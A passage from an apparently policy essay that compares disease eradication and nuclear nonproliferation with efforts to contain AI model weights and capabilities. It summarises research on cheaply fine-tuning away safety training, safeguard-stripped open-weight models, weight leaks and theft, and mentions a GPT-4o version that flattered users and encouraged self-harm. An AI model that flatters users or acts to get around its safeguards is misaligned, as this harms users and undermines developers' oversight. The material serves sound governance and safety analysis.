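These simple methods cut cases from an estimated 3.5 million in 21 countries in 1986 to 25 in four countries in 2016. The campaign still missed target dates in 1995, 2009 and 2015. In *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017) blame the first two failures on lack of money, and the third mainly on armed conflict and on infected dogs in Chad. Conflict had been a problem from the beginning. In 1995 the former US president Jimmy Carter, whose Carter Center leads the campaign, negotiated a ceasefire of several months in Sudan's civil war so that health workers could get in.

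Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked whether it was worth carrying on when so few cases remained and each cost more than ever. They took the campaign's costs from the records of WHO and the Carter Center and filled in missing years with estimates. They then simulated the disease from 1986 to 2030 and compared the campaign with doing nothing at all. They also compared it with a control policy under which countries would, from 2016, only watch for cases and respond to outbreaks. (The researchers worked for WHO and the Carter Center, so they had a stake in the campaign.)

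The campaign looks inexpensive compared with doing nothing. Counting from 1986, it had cost about $34 for each case it prevented by 1996, and in the model this figure falls to $11 by 2020 and $9 by 2030. But in 2009–2014, a country where the disease was still spreading typically spent about $31,000 a year for each case it reported, with a range from $533 to nearly $167,000. The average over the whole campaign is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the last few cases.

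Health economists often measure benefits in disability-adjusted life years, each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. By 2030 the campaign would have cost about $222 for each such year it prevented, well below the $500 that Fitzpatrick and colleagues thought reasonable for a poor country. But this again compares the campaign with doing nothing, which nobody was proposing in 2016.

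If a healthy year of life is valued at $500, eradication had only about an even chance of being more cost-effective than the control policy. The model assumes that the control policy would hold the disease at its 2015 level of 22 cases a year, so eradication would prevent only about 330 cases over 15 years. Most of its benefit would then come from the money countries save when they can eventually stop surveillance, and little of that saving would appear by 2030.

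Eradication did much better when Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted years of life free from the risk of Guinea worm. It was then certain to be more cost-effective if such a year is worth more than 10 cents. I would not put much weight on this result, because the model treats everyone in a country as at risk until WHO certifies that country, even people in the capital who have never drunk from a pond. Much of the measured benefit therefore comes from certification itself.

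The analysis also assumed that the world would be free of the disease by 2020, and it isn't. The Carter Center reported 15 human cases in 2024 and 10 in 2025, but countries still find hundreds of infected animals a year, mostly dogs. Costs in Chad rose steadily after dog infections appeared in 2013, because the campaign had to persuade owners to tie up their dogs and bury fish waste that might infect them. Animal infections have fallen considerably since 2019, so dogs may not prevent eradication as monkeys did for yellow fever. But they have already delayed it by years, when human cases alone would have suggested that the campaign was nearly over.

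### Smallpox after eradication

The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, but laboratories still held the virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox. She worked in the same building as a laboratory studying the virus. Over the next few years, other laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only the two official collections in the United States and Russia remained.

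WHO's member states agreed in 1996 to destroy the remaining collections of smallpox virus in 1999. When the date came, they postponed the destruction, and they have kept postponing it since. Scientists who want to keep the virus say they need it to develop drugs and vaccines in case smallpox returns. Their opponents reply that the collections themselves could be a source of its return.

Destroying the official collections would not have eliminated every sample. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow. The Soviet Union had proposed the eradication campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, but its secret weapons programme went on to produce the virus in bulk, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official there. Eradication made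 the virus more useful as a weapon because other countries had stopped vaccinating.

Even finding every remaining smallpox sample would no longer rule out the virus's return. In 2018 a small Canadian team published an account of how it had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox not known to harm people, from manufactured DNA. The smallpox genome has been public since the 1990s. Making smallpox would still take skill and a suitable laboratory, and DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, but nobody can withdraw the knowledge. Keeping smallpox eradicated now depends partly on people choosing not to recreate it, or on others stopping those who try.

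Governments have taken some precautions against the return of smallpox. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. It also planned to vaccinate about half a million health workers, but fewer than 40,000 came forward. Most people alive today have never had the vaccine, so an outbreak could spread much further than it would have in 1977.

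Smallpox has caused no known outbreak since 1978, and routine vaccination has ended everywhere. Maintaining vaccine stockpiles and two guarded laboratories costs far less than vaccinating every child. The world has therefore gained most of the benefits of eradication, even though eradication is reversible. It helps that almost nobody has anything to gain from bringing smallpox back.

### Nuclear weapons and the states that wanted them

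Many governments have thought they could gain from having nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The main agreement against their spread, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came into force in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers and commits them to pursue disarmament. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

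India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The treaty has worked as well as it has largely because the material for a bomb is hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the type that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Fuel for most power stations contains 3–5%, and weapons usually contain around 90%. Enriching uranium to that level takes an industrial plant. Plutonium, the alternative, requires a reactor and a separate plant to extract it.

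Knowledge has been much less of an obstacle. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya had the drawings and many of the parts, but never got a working enrichment plant.

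Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. At first they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them test for traces of nuclear material, but states can choose whether to accept it.

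Proving that a programme has ended can be as hard as finding one. Iraq had given up its weapons programmes by 2003, but the United States and its allies did not believe it had, and they invaded partly for that reason. Inspectors can also lose track of material they once measured. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA could not verify afterwards what had happened to the uranium.

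Several states have given up nuclear weapons or stopped trying to build them. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. The Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so the government saw less need for the bombs, and keeping them would have made it harder to end the country's isolation. South Korea dropped its programme in the 1970s because the United States, which it relied on for defence, threatened to reconsider their alliance.

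Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In return for giving them up, Ukraine received fuel for its power stations, help with the cost of dismantling, and a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. The promise did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

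Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in exchange for an end to sanctions and isolation. Eight years later, rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. This matters for any future bargain because a state that gives up a weapon usually can't get it back quickly if the other side breaks its word.

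Holding out has sometimes worked. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted their help after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea has faced much harsher and longer sanctions, but has kept building nuclear weapons.

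### Containment or slow leakage?

One argument for calling this containment is that nuclear weapons have spread less than Kennedy forecast. Five countries had tested them by 1964, and only four more have acquired and kept them since, although dozens probably could have. No terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon. If the aim is to keep these weapons from people who can't run an enrichment plant, the policy has not failed so far.

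The other reading is that a determined government can get the bomb if it will accept the hardship. Pakistan and North Korea were poor and faced years of foreign pressure, but both succeeded. No country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon has given it up, so the most important failures of containment have been permanent. Khan's network also shows how one holdout can help the next.

The spread of nuclear weapons seems better described as slow leakage, since four states outside the treaty have them and the effort to stop others can never end. But slowing the spread has been very valuable. Restrictions have held the number of nuclear powers to nine for decades, and some of the states they delayed lost interest in the meantime. This success depended heavily on fissile material being hard to make and the plants that make it being hard to hide. People disagree about whether AI has any equivalent.

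| | What was scarce | What was visible | Who held out | What the last stage cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | Safe access to the last unvaccinated children | About one infection in 200, plus virus in sewage | Armed groups and some parents in Afghanistan and Pakistan | $786 million budgeted for 2026, after roughly $20 billion since 1988 |
| Guinea worm | Safe drinking water and secure access to villages | Almost every human case, but dog infections came as a surprise | Few people refused; conflict and infected dogs kept it going | Typically $31,000 a year per remaining case in 2009–2014 |
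| Smallpox after eradication | Samples of the virus, until laboratories could build a close relative | Outbreaks, but not hidden samples | The United States and Russia keep official stocks; the Soviet Union also had a secret weapons programme | $298 million for the final campaign, then guarded laboratories and vaccine stockpiles |
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Tests and most large plants, though Iraq hid a programme | India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea | Inspections, sanctions and military action, with no end date |

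## Can model weights be recalled once they are out?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can realistically get every copy back, because a new copy needs only disk space. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have spread slowly partly because every new bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium. Private weights are easier to contain, because there are few copies and the developer knows where they are.

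In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have withdrawn in the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

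### One surviving copy is enough

A polio vaccination campaign can miss about one person in six and still succeed. Recalling a file leaves much less margin, because one copy can produce any number of others. In the formula for the critical share, 1 − 1/R₀, this amounts to letting R₀ grow without limit, so the share approaches 100%. A file also doesn't have to keep spreading to survive, whereas a disease disappears if infected people stop passing it on. A hard drive can sit in a drawer for years, as the forgotten smallpox vials did in their storeroom.

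Suppose 10,000 people have a model's weights when governments ban it, and each has only a 0.1% chance of keeping a copy. If they decide independently, the chance that every copy disappears is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.005%

On average, ten people would keep the file. To get even a 50% chance of removing every copy, the ban would have to reduce each person's chance of keeping it to about 0.007%, or one in 14,000.

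The calculation assumes that each person decides independently of everyone else, which is unrealistic. If the 10,000 copies belonged to 100 companies, and each company had a 99.9% chance of deleting all its copies and otherwise kept them all, the chance of removing everything would be 0.999^100, or about 90%. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to comply. If ten of the 10,000 people are determined to keep the file and the rest are certain to delete it, the average chance of keeping it is still 0.1%, but the chance of removing every copy is zero. Dangerous models are likely to attract a few such people, and a ban announced in advance would give them time to make extra copies. No one could check that the last copy was gone, because a file on a disconnected drive leaves nothing for an inspector to detect.

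Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but people were already passing the files directly between their computers, so there was no central server to shut down. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had got the smallest version running on a laptop. In July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. LLaMA was not especially dangerous, so no government made a serious effort to remove the copies. A police campaign would have removed more of them, but people could still have made new copies from any it missed.

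### What takedowns and bans can still do

A ban can make a model much less convenient to use even if it can't remove every copy. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people would have to download a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI produced with Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, that the largest models also take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter. Someone who can store a one-terabyte model at home may still need to rent machines to run it.

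Commercial use would probably fall most, since companies have little reason to risk building products on an outlawed model when legal ones are available. Most casual users would switch to other models too. UK AISI suggests that developers can speed this up by offering a safer replacement for a model they have withdrawn. That should attract people who just want a good model, but it won't attract anyone who wants the old one because it is dangerous.

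Hosting companies could do more to take down models whose safeguards have been disabled. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have versions altered to disable their safeguards, and that platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. A novice can use one of these versions without knowing how to remove a safeguard. Taking them down would put some novices off, though determined ones could look elsewhere.

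Licence terms are weaker than takedowns. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models with bans on guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments maintain although some people break them. This is a good argument for trying to reduce misuse, since each crime that a gun law prevents is a benefit, whatever happens elsewhere. But if the fear is that a model will help someone start a pandemic, one determined user may be enough, and that person is among the least likely to obey the law. A ban can therefore be worthwhile because it suppresses misuse, yet still fail to contain the capability.

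### Safeguards that survive release

Since developers can't recall open-weight models, they need safeguards that still work after an attacker has altered the weights. Ordinary safety training isn't enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) mentions researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to undo this training in a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Some developers instead try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous material. Casper and colleagues conclude that independent testers can defeat even the best of these methods with several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights.

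Models trained without the dangerous material resist retraining for longer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the joint experiment by UK AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford mentioned earlier. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that contained terms associated with biological weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the subject, but just as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

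Two teams improved on filtering in 2026, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are far larger than those tested.

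In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the documents removed by filtering to make the model worse at medicine during its main training. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. That was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. Retraining on that amount restored the model's ability to predict medical text, but even after longer retraining it did worse on medical questions than a model trained with filtering alone.

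Undoing these safeguards still costs very little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins, then measured how much computing it took to restore the lost abilities. Restoring them in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost at most about $80. They estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable text and knew how to train a model. The cost rises with model size, but many criminal groups could afford even a hundred times as much.

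Filtering may be more useful against novices, because someone who needs an AI model to explain basic virology may not know which texts to collect for retraining it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer could leave much of virology out of the training data and still sell an excellent coding assistant, but a model that can't recognise flaws in software will be worse at programming. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones.

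Few developers report using any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. For six of them, the developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, though some may have done more than they published.

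Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version of it that a well-resourced attacker could produce. They also favour releasing models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, which it gave to vetted security partners before publishing the weights. A developer that finds a serious problem at an early stage can still keep the weights private.

### Guarding weights that nobody has published

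Unpublished weights are more like the two official smallpox collections, since a few organisations hold all the copies and can put guards around them. There are usually more than two sites, though, because a popular closed-weight model may run in many data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. Suppose there are ten sites, and each has a 1% chance of losing the file in any year. The chance of getting through one year without a loss is about 90%, but the chance of getting through ten years is only about 37%. (By then, somebody else may have built an equivalent model anyway.)

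Spies and criminals have good reason to steal weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a thief could avoid most of that cost. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, because publishing it would give away the advantage. But governments can lose what they steal or build. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers.

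People who are allowed to have the weights can also leak them. Mistral, a French AI company, gave a customer early access to an unreleased model, and in January 2024 one of the customer's employees posted a compressed copy online. Mistral would be exposed to this sort of leak even if its own offices were perfectly secure.

Bengio and colleagues report that no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy would try to leave no evidence and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

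In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises which attackers each level should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
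| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state-level hackers in most of their top-priority operations |

SL5 is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to resist an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years, up to $1 billion and skills well ahead of anything publicly known. The weights would be kept in isolated rooms on a network with no outside connection. Staff would pass extensive background checks, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

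Thiergart and colleagues also recommend a physical limit on how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights. Copying a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but about three months at a megabit per second. The limit would give guards much more time to notice a theft, even if an attacker had defeated every other protection. It would also make training a model across several sites harder, which companies may not accept.

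No company can reach SL5 quickly. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and say that preparing the buildings and hardware has to begin years in advance. Their draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, but that doesn't commit either company to adopting the standard.

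Developers claim to meet a much more modest standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's standard for models that need extra protection, which is meant to make theft very difficult for "most attackers". These include terrorist organisations, criminal hackers, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. State-sponsored attackers are included only if they use broad, untargeted methods, so the standard seems closest to SL3. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level theft later. The evaluation criticises the company for setting no numerical threshold for adequate security, which makes its claim hard for outsiders to check. Bengio and colleagues note that some other developers had made no public security commitments.

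Anthropic's standard, if it works, would keep model weights from terrorists and criminals. It would not reliably keep them from a major power, and if one obtained them, permanent containment would also depend on that government guarding its copy.

### The US export control on model weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, though few if any models had reached the threshold at the time.

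The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, because a foreign government could download the open model instead. Each new open-weight release could therefore have exempted more closed models, even if it came from China. In effect, the rule treated a level of capability as impossible to contain once weights at that level had been published anywhere.

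Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed the category for model weights.

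The new rule shifts American export policy from controlling model weights to controlling the computing power used to make them. Among other things, it requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Stealing a company's weights is still a crime under trade-secret law. The government also has a voluntary safety review for new models, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight ones.

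### Should governments restrict dangerous open releases?

The best argument for restricting releases is that developers can't undo them, whereas they can still publish a model they were wrong to withhold. Özcan and colleagues add that people may discover a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been misused. They therefore want developers to release the weights of their most capable models only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

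Waiting also has a downside, because users would go without the privacy and flexibility that open-weight models offer. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government develop the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. Models have become much more capable since then, so that conclusion is a weak guide to what governments should do now.

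*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restrictions on open weights are misdirected, because some companies let customers retrain closed models and attackers can use those services to remove safeguards too. Closed models do have this weakness, but the company can still shut the service down.

A more serious objection is that a national ban would move dangerous releases abroad. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors elsewhere downloaded the models. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, so a ban on American releases would not affect most of them. The weakest link can also be a single company, since, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

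MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China and making access to the American market depend on passing a safety review. That would give foreign developers a commercial reason to comply, though a developer with few American customers could ignore the review.

Even without China's cooperation, a national restriction might gain some time if American companies are well ahead of every developer willing to publish an equivalent model. If an equivalent Chinese model is already available, the restriction achieves almost nothing and American users lose a useful product. The case for a ban therefore has to be made separately for each model, and it weakens as foreign developers catch up.

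## Can a capability be contained if others can rebuild it?

Foreign developers catch up partly because an AI capability gets much cheaper to build after someone has built it once, no matter how well the first developer guards the weights. Training a model to label photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give this example and explain why a capability spreads even when its first developer shares nothing. Toner's case against nonproliferation relies on the same mechanism.

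### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

A developer who spends i dollars on training gets a certain number of computing operations, b = f_h(i), which depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), which depends on how good the training methods are. Putting the two together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, any given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount also reaches a higher level than before, which they call the performance effect.

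They imagine three kinds of developer: large investors trying to build the most advanced models, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups. The large investors develop a new capability first. The mid-sized companies can build it later, and eventually individuals can too. By then the large investors have much better models, so they can keep their lead while the original capability spreads to everyone.

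Leading AI developers have also raised their spending, which can widen their lead. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. But a lead disappears if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to stay ahead.

### How fast does the cost fall?

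*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast AI methods are becoming more efficient, all between about threefold and fourfold a year.

The best-known threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in the later phases, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* includes those gains. It takes several scores on a set of standard tests and tracks, from 2023 to 2025, the least computing used to produce a model that reached each score. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the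 median score, and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

Those figures are uncertain. The annual fall in the computing needed to reach a given score ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, depending on the score, and developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests. One critic called the method unreliable but still forecast that the computing needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

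In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year across all phases of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use, and models outgrow the standard tests too quickly for anyone to follow a long trend. Even so, almost all the evidence points to a rapid fall.

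Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears:

| Years later | Cost falls 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $33 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $11 million | $1 million | $40,000 |
| 3 | $12.5 million | $3.7 million | $100,000 | $800 |
| 4 | $6.3 million | $1.2 million | $10,000 | $16 |

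Only large investors and some governments can afford to build the model at $100 million. If the cost falls threefold each year, it will be about $1.2 million after four years, which thousands of mid-sized companies, many university groups and some criminal organisations could also afford. That covers two of the three kinds of developer that Pilz and colleagues describe. If the cost falls tenfold each year, it will be $10,000 after four years, and individuals, the third kind, could afford it too.

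The tenfold figure counts only the amount of computing, and computing is also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the $10,000 would fall to about $2,000 over four years. Running a finished model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the gain from better methods at about threefold a year.

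The table makes rebuilding look easier than it is, because it covers only the final training run. Followers also have to pay staff and run experiments. MiniMax and Z.AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The faster rates also can't safely be extended over many years, because doing so leads to the implausible conclusion that a model that once cost $100 million to train could be trained for $16.

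### Two kinds of target

Toner distinguishes between two things a policy might try to control. A frontier target means the most advanced models at any given time. A fixed-capability target means a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid.

The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. A rule covering the ten most expensive training runs each year would still cover the frontier in 2030, but it would probably miss a new model with the hacking skills of today's best. Preventing misuse mostly requires controlling a fixed level of ability, because terrorists don't need the best model if an older one is good enough.

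Toner illustrates this with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. Suppose scientists kept finding ways to make a bomb with less uranium, enriched to a lower level. At first, governments could monitor large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Later they would have to monitor much smaller quantities, and eventually anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive every year and still be less effective.

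Nuclear technology has not developed like Toner's imaginary case, but AI has moved much closer to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at a threefold annual improvement, a model that took 10,000 leading chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. A government trying to police chips would have to look for increasingly small clusters.

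### Would slower progress, scarce data or secrecy prevent this?

Slower progress would delay the spread of a capability but probably not stop it. If training methods stopped improving and chips continued to improve at the recent rate, the cost of the $100 million model would still fall to $1.2 million in about 11 years. Permanent containment would require the cost to level off at an amount few can afford, and nobody knows whether it will.

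Progress in methods may slow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the apparent improvement in methods came from companies using more computing power. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats an older design, the LSTM, by a larger margin as training runs grow. It was about 6 times as efficient in small experiments and 26 times as efficient in experiments 30 times larger. If the largest training runs stopped growing, this source of efficiency gains would end. Small developers already benefit less from it.

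Epoch AI is not fully convinced. The experiments were so small that applying their results to real models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Models also improved in 2025 without much growth in the computing power used to train them, probably because developers had better data.

Data could be a stronger barrier in biology than in hacking. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, so the price of computing does little to contain specialised biology models. Scarce data might contain a dangerous one better if training it required laboratory results that only a few institutions held. Developers of hacking models can find plenty of public code and documented software flaws. They can also generate new training data, because a computer can check automatically whether an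 exploit works.

Followers also need people who know how to train large models. The leading American companies have an advantage in hiring them, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. But a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Expertise may also become less scarce, because AI could automate much of the research that makes training cheaper.

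Secrecy has not protected leading AI companies' methods for long. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another team has the same idea. Competitors also learn from a successful product that something is possible, even if its maker explains nothing. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors built their own within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, may have taken about a tenth as much computing as o1, although Epoch AI's figure for o1 is mostly guesswork.

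SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle that recurs in each period of recent AI development, in which one company pulls ahead and its competitors then work out what it did. Epoch AI doubts that copying a leader's methods can make up for having a tenth of its computing power, which is roughly what MiniMax and Z.AI had relative to Anthropic in 2025. That is a reason to expect American companies to stay ahead at the frontier. But a follower that never overtakes them can still reach every dangerous level of capability that they reached earlier.

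### Training on a leader's answers

A follower can save still more by distilling a leading model, which means training its own model on the leader's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much computing to train. For modern models, which have a much wider range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold. It doubts that a copy 100 times smaller could keep the same broad abilities.

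Transferring a capability to another model does not take very much material. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation that month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab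 of distilling models* (2026).

In a joint advisory, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry researcher who said that distillation is a common technique and that the accusations are meant to hold China back.

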